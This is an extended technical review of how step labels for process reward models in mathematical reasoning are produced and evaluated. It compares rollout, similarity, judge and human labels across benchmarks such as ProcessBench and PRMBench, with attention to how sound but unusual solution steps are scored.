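Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) distinguish soundness from value in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*. They use "reward" for a backward-looking assessment of whether the steps already written are correct, and "value" for a forward-looking assessment of whether the finished solution will be.

They also show that a model can learn value without extra rollouts. They sample many complete solutions and label every prefix of each one 1 if the solution ends correctly and 0 if it doesn't. They then train the model to minimise squared error on these labels. If a prefix occurs in n solutions and m of them end correctly, the error is smallest when the model scores that prefix m/n. This is a soft estimate in which the solutions that share a prefix serve as its rollouts. Most long prefixes occur only once,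 so in practice the model has to generalise from similar ones.

Correctness and success diverge more on some tasks than on others. Yu and colleagues compared labels for logical correctness alone with labels that also required a step to contribute to the correct answer. The labels agreed 98.6% of the time on GSM8K, but only 56.9% of the time on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In that game, a correct step can leave numbers that can't make 24. Given 1, 1, 4 and 6, for example, the step 4 + 6 = 10 is correct, but 10, 1 and 1 can make at most 20.

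The difference affected how well each model guided a solver step by step. In the Game of 24, the value model led the solver to correct answers, but a model trained on correctness alone did not. On GSM8K, 65.8% of the final candidate solutions were correct with the value model and 65.9% with the correctness model. Grade-school problems like those in GSM8K may therefore make the two models look more interchangeable than they are, and GSM8K is the only dataset on which Wang and colleagues compared their labels with human ones.

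*DuaShepherd* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the scores of two models, one trained on the human labels of PRM800K to judge correctness and the other trained on Math-Shepherd's labels to predict success. When the models chose from 64 solutions by Mistral-7B to each of 500 MATH problems, each model alone picked a correct solution for 47.2% of the problems, and the product of their scores did so for 49.8%. With a stronger solver, the product scored 82.4%, compared with 82.0% for the better single model. These gains fit the idea that the two kinds of label contain different information, but combining any two imperfect models might help a little.

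### What "path-agnostic" means

A label is path-agnostic if it does not depend on which route a solution takes to the answer. Rollout labels are path-agnostic only in a limited sense. Both estimates are calculated from the count K, which depends on the prefix, the completer, the known answer and chance, and neither uses a reference step. If two prefixes have the same value for a given completer, their counts follow the same distribution, so their labels are equal on average, however different the routes. Individual labels may still differ by chance.

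The label applies to the whole prefix, and only indirectly to its last step. A sound step after a fatal error gets a low label, and a step that adds nothing gets roughly the same label as the prefix before it. This is why Zhang and colleagues delete every step after the first one labelled incorrect. The method also needs a kind of reference, because somebody has to supply the correct final answer.

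The more serious limit is that the labels depend on the completer. The fourth-difference step has a high value if the completer can use finite differences, but may have a low one if its training did not include them. Xie and colleagues object to this dependence, which means that conventional solutions can influence the labels without appearing in the formula. Math-Shepherd's completer was trained on the worked solutions in MetaMATH, and is probably more reliable when it continues along routes that are common there. Rollout labels treat two routes equally if their values are equal, but an unusual route may not have the same value as an ordinary one that is just as sound.

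### A completer that never fails

A perfect completer, one that reaches the correct answer from every prefix from which anyone could reach it, would pass every sound step. If each line of the prefix is true or justified, the problem is still as solvable as it was at the start, and the completer can use those lines or ignore them. The value would therefore be 1 after the factorisation, after the fourth difference, and after a true remark that is irrelevant to the problem.

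The same argument applies to unsound steps, because a perfect completer can also ignore or correct a false line. After the slip that put (x + 3) in place of (x − 3), it could point out that 3 is a root and −3 need not be, fix the factor, and finish at 24. The value is again 1, and so are both estimates. In a mathematics problem, where the solver can always start again, a perfect completer would pass every step, so its labels would not distinguish sound steps from unsound ones. An agent's actions can be different because some cannot be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

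If the completer were not allowed to retract anything, the sign slip would fail, but the asserted fourth root would still pass because that error does not affect the answer.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, make a similar argument about very capable completers, which they call provers. A prover that can succeed from any step cannot separate good steps from bad ones. If a solver just restates the question, a strong prover succeeds as often after the restatement as before it, so the step gets a high label even though it adds nothing. A very weak prover cannot separate steps well either, because it fails from nearly all of them.

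Luo and colleagues avoid both extremes by filtering the problems. They sample 32 solutions to each problem and drop it if all are correct or all are wrong. The model solves the remaining problems some of the time, so a good or bad step could change the result. Rollout labels can distinguish steps only because the completer is fallible, even though people often attribute the method's errors to weak completers.

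### The quartic, scored by rollouts

The table below compares similarity rewards with soft estimates for three steps in the quartic problem. The rollout counts are invented. Completer A can use finite differences. Completer B can't, but it sometimes reaches 24 without using the identity. Both continue easily from the asserted root, because only arithmetic remains.

| Step | Sound? | Similarity reward | Completer A (invented) | Completer B (invented) |
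|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − r) | yes | 1.00 | 6 of 8 = 0.75 | 5 of 8 = 0.63 |
| fourth difference of p equals 24 | yes | 0.14 | 7 of 8 = 0.88 | 2 of 8 = 0.25 |
| p(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) | no | 0.86 | 8 of 8 = 1.00 | 8 of 8 = 1.00 |

By similarity, the factorisation ranks first, the asserted root second and the fourth difference last. With completer A, the asserted root ranks first, the fourth difference second and the factorisation last. The fourth difference, which is unusual but sound, still ranks below the unsound asserted root. But its label rises from 0.14 to 0.88, so a solver that uses it no longer appears to have blundered. Its lead over the factorisation, the reference step, means little, because a difference of one success in eight could easily reverse if the completer tried again.

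Completer B ranks the fourth difference last, as the similarity reward does, even though the calculation used no reference step. The hard estimate doesn't show this ranking, because every count in the table is above zero and so all three steps get a 1. If completer B's true success rate from the fourth difference is 25%, all eight rollouts will fail about one time in ten, and the hard estimate will then be 0. The asserted root has almost no chance of getting a 0 this way.

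## Which labels agree better with human judgements of steps?

The most direct comparison favours rollout labels over similarity labels, but it is small and uses easy problems. For harder problems, most of the evidence comes from reward models trained on the labels, and rollout labels look much worse there. One model trained on rollout labels rejected more than half of the correct solutions to a set of olympiad problems.

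### 160 steps from grade-school problems

Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps from GSM8K training problems by hand, then checked how often automatic methods gave the same labels. To label steps by similarity, they used DIVERSE's two matching rules, one based on meaning and the other on numbers. To label steps by rollouts, they used the hard estimate with four continuations per step.

| Method | Model | Agreement with human labels | Steps out of 160 |
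|---|---|---|---|
| Matching by meaning | DeBERTa | 61.3% | 98 |
| Matching by meaning | LLaMA2-13B | 75.6% | 121 |
| Matching by number | none | 75.0% | 120 |
| Rollouts | LLaMA2-13B | 85.0% | 136 |

A completer with 70 billion parameters reached 86%, only one or two steps more. Model size mattered far more for the meaning rule, which gained 23 steps when LLaMA2-13B replaced the much smaller DeBERTa. Many of that rule's errors therefore came from poor language inference, and a current model might narrow the gap further.

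With LLaMA2-13B in both roles, rollouts disagreed with the human labels on 24 steps and the meaning rule on 39. If the two methods never erred on the same step, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Any overlap in their errors would make chance a less likely explanation, so the advantage of rollouts is probably real, at least for problems like these.

But grade-school problems suit rollouts, because correctness and success almost always coincide on GSM8K, as Yu and colleagues found.

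The completer's MetaMATH training had probably also included the problems behind the 160 steps, which would have helped its labels match the human ones. When Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA2-70B on GSM8K without those problems, its labels were markedly further from the human ones. They inferred that a completer should be trained on the questions in advance.

The 85% accuracy was not measured on the published Math-Shepherd labels, which came from a different completer and twice as many rollouts per step. In the 160-step test, the hard estimate became less accurate beyond four rollouts, apparently because the extra rollouts caused more wrong steps to be labelled correct.

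The test also doesn't score unconventional but correct steps separately. If eight of the 160 steps were like this, a method could reject all eight and still agree with the human labels on 95% of the steps.

### Engineering solutions with known intermediate values

*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) examines matching in more detail. Its benchmark uses computer programs to generate engineering problems along with reference solutions, so every intermediate value is known exactly. Milestones are the intermediate values that the question doesn't already give.

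In the current version of the paper (October 2026), five language models each solved 60 problems. Fifteen engineering experts, three for each branch, labelled the 300 solutions step by step. Gull and colleagues used these labels to compare six ways of scoring a solution. Some rely on a judge, a language model prompted to assess the work.

| Scoring method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Step matching, judges related to the solvers | compares steps with reference steps by number and meaning, and sends some unmatched steps to judges | score of 0.379 |
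| Step matching, unrelated judges | the same, with judges from other model families | score of 0.378 |
| Process reward models | flag any step that scores below 0.5 | 54% of the best model's flags were right |
| Milestone matching | looks for each reference value anywhere in the solution | F1 of 0.926 |
| Milestone matching with an arithmetic check | also recalculates the arithmetic shown | 87% of arithmetic flags were right, but they caught only 32% of wrong steps |
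| Milestone matching with a judge | also asks a judge about values the matching missed | F1 of 0.958 |

The F1 figures and the two step-matching figures are not on the same scale. The F1 figures measure agreement with the experts about which milestones a solution reached. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of credited milestones that the experts also credited and the share of the experts' milestones that the method found. The step-matching figures seem to be scores that the method gave to solutions, so they mainly show that changing the judges made almost no difference. Step matching did poorly in a simpler test against the experts. Excluding answers that the experts called partly right, it agreed with them about the final answer in 74.7% of solutions, compared with 98.6% for a dedicated answer check.

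Milestone matching is the less strict kind of similarity because it counts values anywhere and in any order. The judge can also recognise a value in an equivalent form. The figures of 0.926 without the judge and 0.958 with it come from separate scoring runs. The comparable figure without the judge is 0.921, so the judge seems to help slightly more than the table shows.

A method can have high agreement about milestones and still treat different routes unequally. In one problem, the task is to find the vorticity, ∂v/∂x − ∂u/∂y, at x = 1.3 for a flow with velocities u = −xy and v = x² − 2y². The reference solution calculates the two derivatives at that point, 2.6 and −1.3, and subtracts to get 3.9. One model subtracted first, got a vorticity of 3x everywhere, and then substituted x = 1.3. Its solution is correct and arguably neater, but it gets credit for only one of three milestones because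 it doesn't include the values 2.6 and −1.3.

The judge correctly labelled the other two values as unnecessary for this solution. Gull and colleagues still withhold credit in such cases, because the judge too often gives that label to missing values. They tested it with 88 false milestones, made by multiplying real ones by 1.37, and it called 22 of them "not needed". Their rule penalises some valid routes, but a looser one would let real omissions through.

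Experts later read a sample of cases in which the judge had ruled a milestone missing. In 33 of 96 readings, they said the solution's route did not need that milestone. This rate applies only to apparent omissions, not to all steps, but it suggests that when a solution fails to match a milestone, it has often taken a valid alternative route.

By milestone matching alone, Claude Sonnet 5 covers 90.3% of the reference values and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash covers 86.1%. Excluding the milestones that the judge considered unnecessary raises these figures to 98.4% and 98.2%, which shrinks the gap from 4.2 percentage points to 0.2. Most of the original gap therefore reflected how closely each model followed the reference route rather than a difference in reasoning.

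None of the six methods labels steps by rollouts. The closest are the three process reward models, two of which Zhang and colleagues trained on labels that combine rollouts with a judge's verdicts. The best of the three ranked steps fairly well, but in solutions with a correct final answer, only about a quarter of the steps it flagged were ones the experts had marked wrong, so it rejected many sound steps. The reward models were trained mostly on mathematics, so these errors may reflect a lack of training on engineering.

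### How ProcessBench scores a reward model

The usual test for harder mathematics is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has 3,400 solutions by twelve language models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two collections of mostly olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. People with doctoral-level mathematical training marked the first wrong step in each solution or declared the whole solution correct, and a reward model has to do the same.

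Its results appear in two columns. One gives the share of flawed solutions in which the model picks out exactly the right step as the first error. The other gives the share of correct solutions that it passes without flagging anything. F1 is again a harmonic mean, this time of the two columns:

F1 = 2 × errors found × correct passed / (errors found + correct passed).

A model that approves every step passes 100% of correct solutions but finds no errors, so its F1 is 0. A model that always rejects the first step also scores badly, because it passes no correct solutions. But the second column matters more than F1 for judging tolerance, because it shows how often a model rejects work that people accept.

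That column is hard to score well in because a correct solution counts as a failure if the model wrongly flags even one step, and the 339 correct solutions from OlympiadBench average 8.7 steps. A model with an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting each sound step would pass only about 40% of solutions of that length.

### Training on rollouts, judges and people

Zhang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, used ProcessBench in January 2025 to compare sources of training labels. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once with rollouts, using the hard estimate with eight continuations per step, and once with a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They trained one reward model on each set of labels, a third on about 264,000 human-labelled examples in PRM800K, and a fourth on the rollout labels that Wang and colleagues had published. The table gives percentages, except for F1, which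 is an average over all four parts of the benchmark.

| Source of labels | GSM8K: errors found | GSM8K: correct passed | OlympiadBench: errors found | OlympiadBench: correct passed | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Wang and colleagues | 46.4 | 95.9 | 7.4 | 93.8 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Zhang and colleagues | 62.3 | 91.2 | 12.7 | 41.3 | 40.1 |
| Judge, same solutions | 44.0 | 99.0 | 24.7 | 97.1 | 46.5 |
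| People (PRM800K) | 53.1 | 95.3 | 35.7 | 87.3 | 56.5 |

On GSM8K, the model trained on the Qwen team's rollout labels had the highest F1 of the four, 74.0, compared with 68.2 for the one trained on human labels. This fits Wang and colleagues' good result on 160 steps from the same kind of problem. The advantage disappears on harder problems. On OlympiadBench, the rollout-trained model passed 41.3% of the 339 solutions that human annotators had accepted, and rejected about 199. The model trained on the judge's labels rejected about 10, and the one trained on human labels about 43.

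The rollout-trained model also found fewer errors than the judge-trained and human-trained models, so its low pass rate did not come from catching more errors. If mistakes were spread evenly and independently over the steps, the rollout-trained model would have rejected about 10% of sound steps, compared with 0.3% for the judge-trained model and 1.5% for the human-trained one. These figures are rough because solutions vary in length and some steps are harder to assess than others.

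By comparison, the model trained on the labels from Wang and colleagues passed 93.8% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions but found only 7.4% of the errors, about 49 out of 661. A model that passes nearly everything will also pass most unusual steps, so its high pass rate is poor evidence that it can distinguish an unusual step from a wrong one.

### From the trained models back to the labels

ProcessBench tests reward models, whose mistakes don't exactly match the mistakes in their labels. The comparison between rollouts and the judge is the cleanest because both sets of labels cover the same solutions, and it is reasonable to attribute most of the difference between 41.3% and 97.1% to the rollout labels. The two sets agreed on the location of the error in only around 40% of the solutions, though this alone doesn't show which was right.

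The reward model had to generalize to other solvers' solutions to new problems, so the 59% figure doesn't mean that 59% of the rollout labels on correct solutions were wrong. The model may have learned to predict failure when a problem looks hard, whether or not the latest step is sound.

The human labels are harder to compare with the other two because they cover different solutions, all to MATH problems, and include fewer than a third as many examples. They led to a better result on olympiad problems despite that disadvantage, but the choice of solutions could have contributed as well as the labels. The human labels also did not lead to the highest pass rate. PRM800K labelers were told to reject steps that they could not verify quickly, and a model trained on such labels might reject some hard but sound steps.

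The judge's 97.1% also calls for some caution, because its reward model found only a quarter of the errors. In the engineering study by Gull and colleagues, the judges on the step-matching panels accepted 90% to 97% of the wrong steps they were shown, excluding solutions by the weakest solver, Llama 3.1 70B. Judges may therefore accept unusual steps partly because they accept most steps.

Training choices can matter as much as the source of the labels. Two reward models trained on similar rollout labels gave different results on OlympiadBench. The model that Wang and colleagues released passed 71.1% of the correct solutions and found 15.0% of the errors. The version that Zhang and colleagues trained on the published Math-Shepherd data, starting from a Qwen model, passed 93.8% of the correct solutions and found 7.4% of the errors.

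Results on other benchmarks vary in the same way. According to *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), the released Math-Shepherd model tends to report errors too early, so it often flags correct steps near the beginning of a solution. Another reward model, Skywork-PRM-7B, correctly classified 93.0% of wrong steps but only 22.7% of correct ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the opposite problem, high scores for plausible wrong steps, and attributes it partly to training data with more correct steps than incorrect ones. This imbalance could make a reward model lenient even if every label were right.

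More recent results still favour careful step labels for finding errors. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model trained on pseudo-labels, which stand in for real annotations, had a very low F1 on ProcessBench. The best overall result came from a Qwen reward model trained with additional large-scale step supervision.

The ranking changes when the task is to choose a good answer. Zhang and colleagues had their reward models pick one of eight solutions to each problem in seven sets of mathematics and science questions. The model trained on rollout labels averaged 65.9% correct, compared with 65.3% for judge labels and 64.9% for human labels. These differences are small, and a majority vote among the eight answers did better than all three, at 66.2%. Wang and colleagues also found that their rollout labels beat PRM800K's human labels at choosing solutions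 to MATH problems. They attributed this to having four times as much data and to using solutions more like those of the solvers they tested.

These findings are consistent because a reward model gets credit on ProcessBench for detecting flawed working behind a right answer, but gets none from a score based on final answers. Someone who only wants more correct answers may reasonably prefer rollout labels, even though they match human judgements of steps less well.

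### The missing score for unusual steps

ProcessBench cannot show whether the 199 rejected solutions were unusual. Some may have used an unfamiliar method, while others may have been ordinary solutions to hard problems. The benchmark may also underrepresent unusual solutions. The annotators found the olympiad problems difficult, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. They also discarded a solution unless three annotators, out of at most five, agreed about it, which removed about 30% of the total. For example, a solution that uses finite differences might be discarded because annotators disagreed about it after seeing a reference solution that factorises.

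*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to providing a separate score. One part of the benchmark tests whether reward models accept different correct solutions to the same problem. It consists of 165 solutions to PRM800K problems by QwQ, a reasoning model, left after incorrect ones were filtered out. None contains a wrong step, so any step a reward model flags as wrong is a false alarm.

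The fourteen process reward models in the test averaged 95.3 out of 100, close to the human score of 96.2. The Math-Shepherd model scored lowest, at 86.1, while RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, whose training roughly followed the Math-Shepherd method, scored highest, at 99.8. Both were trained on rollout labels, so it is hard to draw any conclusion about rollouts in general from these scores.

A model can also easily score high on these solutions by approving everything. MetaMath-13B, a general mathematics model prompted to act as a critic, scored 99.5 on them but only 49.4 on the whole benchmark. Song and colleagues did not choose the solutions for being unusual, so a second solution by another model may use the same method as the first in slightly different words.

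No published study appears to score unusual correct steps separately. The engineering study comes close to having the necessary data, because its experts could label a step "alternative correct" when it was valid but departed from the reference. Counting how often each scoring method rejected those steps would directly test its tolerance for unconventional reasoning, if the study also counted how many wrong steps each method accepted. Gull and colleagues do not report such a count, and they would also need to add rollout labels to their six methods.

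## When do rollouts mark down a sound but unusual step?

Suppose a solver opens the quartic problem with the fourth difference and the step gets a low score. The calculation used no reference step, so the score can't reflect a mismatch with one. The completer may be unable to finish the route, which gives the step a low value even though it is sound. Or the completer may be able to finish it occasionally, but failed in all eight rollouts by chance. Possibly the rollouts succeeded and the label was correct, but a process reward model trained on more ordinary solutions misjudged the step in a new solution.

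These causes need different fixes. Extra rollouts reduce the effect of bad luck, but they don't make a completer able to use finite differences. Improving the completer doesn't help if the reward model was trained on very few such steps.

### Eight failures in a row

Let p be the value of the prefix that ends with the unusual step. Each rollout then fails with probability 1 − p. If the rollouts are independent, two of them both fail with probability (1 − p)(1 − p), and every further rollout contributes another factor of 1 − p. For N rollouts,

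P(all N fail) = (1 − p)^N.

This is the probability that the hard estimate is 0. Setting it to 5% and solving for N gives the number of rollouts that would make such a miss rare.

| Value p | Chance that all 8 rollouts fail | Rollouts needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | 299 |
| 0.05 | 66% | 59 |
| 0.2 | 17% | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 5 |

A sound step rarely gets a 0 if the completer reaches the right answer from it half the time, but if the completer succeeds only one time in twenty, the step gets a 0 about two times in three. The risk also adds up over a solution. If three sound steps each have a value of 0.2, there is a 42% chance that at least one gets a 0. Discarding everything after the first step labelled wrong, as Zhang and colleagues do, then also removes the sound steps that follow.

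Eight failed rollouts are weak evidence that a step is hopeless, because a step with a 31% chance of success per rollout would still fail eight times in a row 5% of the time. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* proposes training on the count of successes, which preserves that uncertainty.

The soft estimate has no such sharp cutoff, but it offers an unusual step little protection. Its average is p regardless of the number of rollouts, so a sound step with p = 0.05 gets an average label of 0.05 with either eight or eight hundred rollouts, though the label varies less with eight hundred.

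### Why an unusual step tends to have a low value

A step can be rare without being hard to continue. A rollout can also succeed in two ways, by carrying the unusual idea through or by dropping it and solving the problem with a familiar method. Suppose the completer stays on the unusual route with probability q, succeeds with probability a when it stays, and succeeds with probability b when it goes back. Then

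p = qa + (1 − q)b.

The value of *a* tends to be small because of how models learn. If a completer almost never writes a step, the solutions it learned from probably seldom contained that step or showed what to do next. Reinforcement learning on the model's own solutions adds few examples, because a step with a probability of one in a thousand comes up about once in a thousand attempts. But *q* may be large, since language models often continue whatever text they are given.

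With invented figures of q = 0.9, a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, the value is 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.15, and there is a 27% chance that eight rollouts all fail. The completer would solve the problem 60% of the time with its own method, but it has trouble continuing from the unusual step, even though the step is correct.

### Building on a stronger model's reasoning

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested whether models can build on partial reasoning by a stronger model, which they call the guide. For each weaker model, they selected the problems that it solved at most once in eight tries. They cut off the reasoning of a guide (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B or QwQ-32B) on those problems after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its length and put it at the start of the weaker model's own thinking. The weaker model then continued to an answer. Its success rate is the average value of the guides' prefixes,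 with the weaker model as completer.

The mathematics test covered ten open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On the shared set, which contains only problems that all ten had failed to solve more than once, their success rates ranged from 3.0% to 9.2%. On the individual sets, which contain each model's own failures, the rates ranged from 19.7% to 35.0%. R1-Qwen-32B, the best model on the shared set, succeeded there 4.1% of the time when given a fifth of the guide's reasoning and still only 14.2% when given four fifths.

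If every prefix on the shared set had a value p of 0.092, the highest of those averages, all eight rollouts would fail 46% of the time. Values vary between prefixes, and because (1 − p)^8 is convex, variation around the same average can only raise that percentage.

Even the low success rates overstate the models' ability, because some prefixes already contained the correct answer. On the individual sets, Li and Goyal found that this was true of 18.6% of prefixes, while the average success rate was 26.7%. When R1-Qwen-1.5B was given 80% of the guide's reasoning, the prefix contained the correct answer 46.2% of the time, but the model answered correctly only 43.0% of the time, so in some cases it must have been given the correct answer and still answered incorrectly.

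The seven models tested did better on coding, with rates of 20.9% to 47.3% on the shared set and 36.2% to 56.4% on the individual sets. When Li and Goyal closed the thinking section right after the guide's text and forced an immediate answer, the models still passed 35.1% to 46.7% of the time on the individual sets, so most of the success came from what the guide had already worked out. With the longest prefixes, two of the seven models did about five points worse when they kept thinking than when they answered immediately.

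The guide's unfamiliar style doesn't seem to explain the models' failures. Li and Goyal tested the models on problems that each had solved eight times out of eight. After a guide's prefix, all fifteen models in the study still solved between 98.1% and 99.7% of these. A familiar guide didn't help on the hard problems either. Qwen3-1.7B had learned partly from Qwen3-235B's output, yet it succeeded 25.6% of the time after that model's prefixes and 33.4% after DeepSeek-R1's.

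The near-perfect scores on easy problems don't prove that the models followed the guides, because they could have used their own methods instead. This doesn't matter for rollout labels, since a rollout counts if it ends at the right answer. A sound but unfamiliar step should therefore usually get a good label on a problem that the completer solves reliably. It risks a bad label mainly on problems near or beyond the limit of the completer's ability.

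This evidence is indirect, because Li and Goyal chose problems for their difficulty and did not look for unusual steps. They also did not check that each step in the prefixes was sound. Long reasoning of this kind often includes false starts, so some prefixes may have misled the models. The models are also small by current standards, and newer ones would solve many of these problems unaided. But the test selects problems by how hard they are for each model, so a stronger model would face harder problems.

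### Handing over ordinary solutions

*Reasoning Relay* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results, using all 5,000 test problems in MATH instead of only the ones a model fails. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-70B wrote full solutions. Lu and colleagues cut each solution where the tokens so far accounted for 25%, 50% and 75% of its total log-probability, and had a smaller model from each family write one continuation. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

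| Author of the prefix | Model that continues | Working alone | After 25% | After 50% | After 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B | Gemma 1B | 36.3 | 41.8 | 49.9 | 55.3 |
| Gemma 4B | Llama 8B | 47.8 | 43.6 | 53.2 | 63.8 |
| Llama 70B | Gemma 1B | 36.3 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 42.0 |
| Llama 70B | Llama 8B | 47.8 | 42.2 | 46.3 | 50.1 |

The small models could often use the partial solutions they received. Gemma 1B scored 19 points higher when it continued Gemma 4B's solutions from the last cut than when it worked alone. This fits Li and Goyal's results, since MATH contains many problems a small model can solve.

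Lu and colleagues conclude that reasoning passes more easily between models of the same family, but their figures support this only weakly. On Gemma 4B's prefixes, Llama 8B did better than Gemma 1B at every cut. But Gemma 1B is the weaker model, so a fairer comparison is how much better each model did on Gemma's prefixes than on Llama's. At the first two cuts, this gap was about four points larger for Gemma 1B than for Llama 8B, which suggests a family effect. At the last cut, both models did 13 to 14 points better on Gemma's prefixes, so by then it seems to have mattered more which model wrote the prefix than whether the model continuing it was from the same family.

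Llama 8B's early results are more worrying for rollout labels. Given the first quarter of another model's solution, it did worse than when it started from scratch, by 4.2 points with Gemma 4B's openings and 5.6 with Llama 70B's. Some of those openings contained mistakes, since Gemma 4B got only 68.1% of the problems right and Llama 70B only 60.8%, but both models were more accurate than Llama 8B. An opening from a better solver can evidently make a weaker model less likely to reach the right answer, even on ordinary problems that don't particularly favor unusual methods.

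### What the completer has seen before

Wang and colleagues tested estimates on 160 hand-labelled steps. Using a larger completer or drawing more rollouts brought the soft estimates closer to the human labels, but the larger completer hardly improved the hard estimates.

The drop in quality when the completer had not trained on the problems behind those steps is more informative. Its training set lacked at most 160 of roughly 7,500 problems, so the completer can hardly have become much worse at arithmetic, but it had no practice on those particular problems.

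For GSM8K, that training uses worked solutions, which are effectively references. A completer trained on them may do well from any sound step because it has partly memorized the answer, or it may do well only from steps that resemble the solution it was trained on. The test doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests rollout labels on a wider range of problems, using four open models as completers on the human-labelled solutions in ProcessBench, with eight rollouts per step. It also estimates from 16 attempts how often each completer solved each problem from scratch. The rollout labels sometimes placed the first error too early, or marked an error in a solution that had none. These mistakes were concentrated in problems that the completer rarely solved. The solutions were not selected for being unusual, so ordinary sound steps are evidently marked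 down on hard problems too, and an unusual step has a further disadvantage.

This may also explain much of why a reward model trained on rollout labels passed only 41.3% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions. Completers often fail Olympiad problems, so a reward model could easily learn from its labels to associate hard material with error.

### A good label and a scorer that misses it

Even perfect labels cover only the solutions in the training set. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that a reward model may have to judge steps in a style missing from its training data. In their example, the task is to find the largest of five numbers, given the ten sums of their pairs. GPT-4o analyses and calculates, Qwen-72B sets up equations, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5B tries out cases. A reward model trained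 on one model's solutions may misjudge another's.

Their remedy is to show the reward model examples. Before it scores a step, a search finds similar problems with labelled solutions, then finds similar steps in those solutions. Both the problems and the steps go into the prompt, with an instruction to ignore them if they don't help. The average F1 on ProcessBench was 59.9 with no examples, 63.0 with similar steps only, 65.0 with similar problems only, and 65.8 with both.

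So unfamiliar problems seem to have been the bigger handicap, and similar steps added just 0.8 on average once similar problems were there. The gain was 2.9 on Omni-MATH, where the problems are hardest, but there were slight losses on GSM8K and MATH. For a truly unusual step, however, the search may find nothing relevant. It could even do harm if the nearest match is a similar-looking step that is wrong. Zhu and colleagues mention that p can stand for a prime in one problem and a probability in another, which is why they search for similar problems first.

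A reward model may also become less reliable as the solver changes. Wang and colleagues used theirs to choose among 256 solutions by Mistral-7B to each of 500 MATH problems. Its choices were correct on 37.3% of the problems, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. Reinforcement learning with the same kind of reward model improved the solver, but the reward model's choices were then correct on 41.1%, compared with 42.3% for the vote. Wang and colleagues suspect that the reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the improved solver. The new solutions may have differed from those the reward model was trained on, or training may have already pushed every solution towards high scores, making the scores less useful for choosing between them.

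It is unclear, though, whether learned scorers are usually too harsh on unfamiliar work. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* describes leniency towards plausible wrong steps, both in models that output a score directly and in models that generate a written judgement. Song and colleagues found an extreme case in RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, which scored 99.8 on alternative correct solutions in PRMBench but recognised only 13.0% of the benchmark's wrong steps. Such a model would probably accept a fluent but unusual step because it accepts most steps.

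### More rollouts, a stronger completer, or several

Drawing more rollouts is the simplest remedy, but it takes a lot of compute. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) warns that correct steps may look wrong when the completer fails within a limited number of attempts. It reports that eight rollouts for each of nearly a million steps take about 23,000 hours on A100 processors. At the same time per rollout, the 59 rollouts per step that a value of 0.05 calls for would take about 170,000 hours. The extra rollouts would keep many sound steps from being marked down under the hard estimate, but none under the soft one.

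A stronger completer raises the value itself, so it helps with both estimates. In *Athena*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Mistral-7B with the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B on solutions to 50 problems from PRM800K. With eight rollouts per step, the hard estimates were right for 78.2% of steps with Mistral-7B and 83.4% with Qwen2.5-72B. The improvement is modest, partly because a stronger completer also recovers from more wrong steps.

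A strong solver can still be a poor completer. Li and Goyal also interrupted models partway through problems they could solve and inserted reasoning about a different question. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the fifteen at mathematics, then reached the right answer only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B did so 98.4% of the time. An unusual but sound step is much less distracting, and AM-Thinking-32B solved 98.1% of its easy problems after a guide's prefix. But a completer that can't use a step must be able to ignore it, and ordinary test scores don't measure that ability. Reinforcement learning seems to help. In two small models, it raised the success rate after distracting text by 15 to 29 points and the rate after a guide's prefix by 8 to 9 points.

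Several different completers offer a kind of insurance, because one of them may know a method that the others don't. Sun and colleagues draw rollouts for each step from more than one model. If two completers have values p₁ and p₂ for the same prefix, and each writes four rollouts, then

P(all 8 fail) = (1 − p₁)⁴(1 − p₂)⁴.

If two completers succeed from a sound step with probabilities p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.5, four rollouts from each will all fail 5.8% of the time. Eight rollouts from the first completer alone would all fail 85% of the time, and eight from the second only 0.4%, but nobody knows in advance which completer is familiar with which method. An even split can't do worse than a single completer with the average success rate, here 0.26, whose eight rollouts would all fail 9.0% of the time. These numbers assume that a step is accepted if any rollout from either completer succeeds, which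 also makes wrong steps more likely to be accepted.

Wang, Liu and colleagues combine completers more cautiously. They keep a label only if the weak and the strong completer agree on it, and 94.1% of the labels they kept were right. The three accuracy figures also make it possible to work out what was lost. When two yes-or-no labels conflict, exactly one is right. If A is the share of steps on which the completers agree, the two accuracies therefore add up to

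0.782 + 0.834 = 2(0.941A) + (1 − A),

which makes A about 0.70. So the rule drops roughly 30% of the steps, and the strong completer was right about just under 60% of those. A sound step that only the strong completer can finish is among them. The rule spares such a step a false label, but the reward model never learns that it was good. If both completers fail, the step stays in the training set as an error.

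Dividing by the completer's general success rate is another way to correct for weakness. Ding and colleagues use

corrected label = min(c/s, 1),

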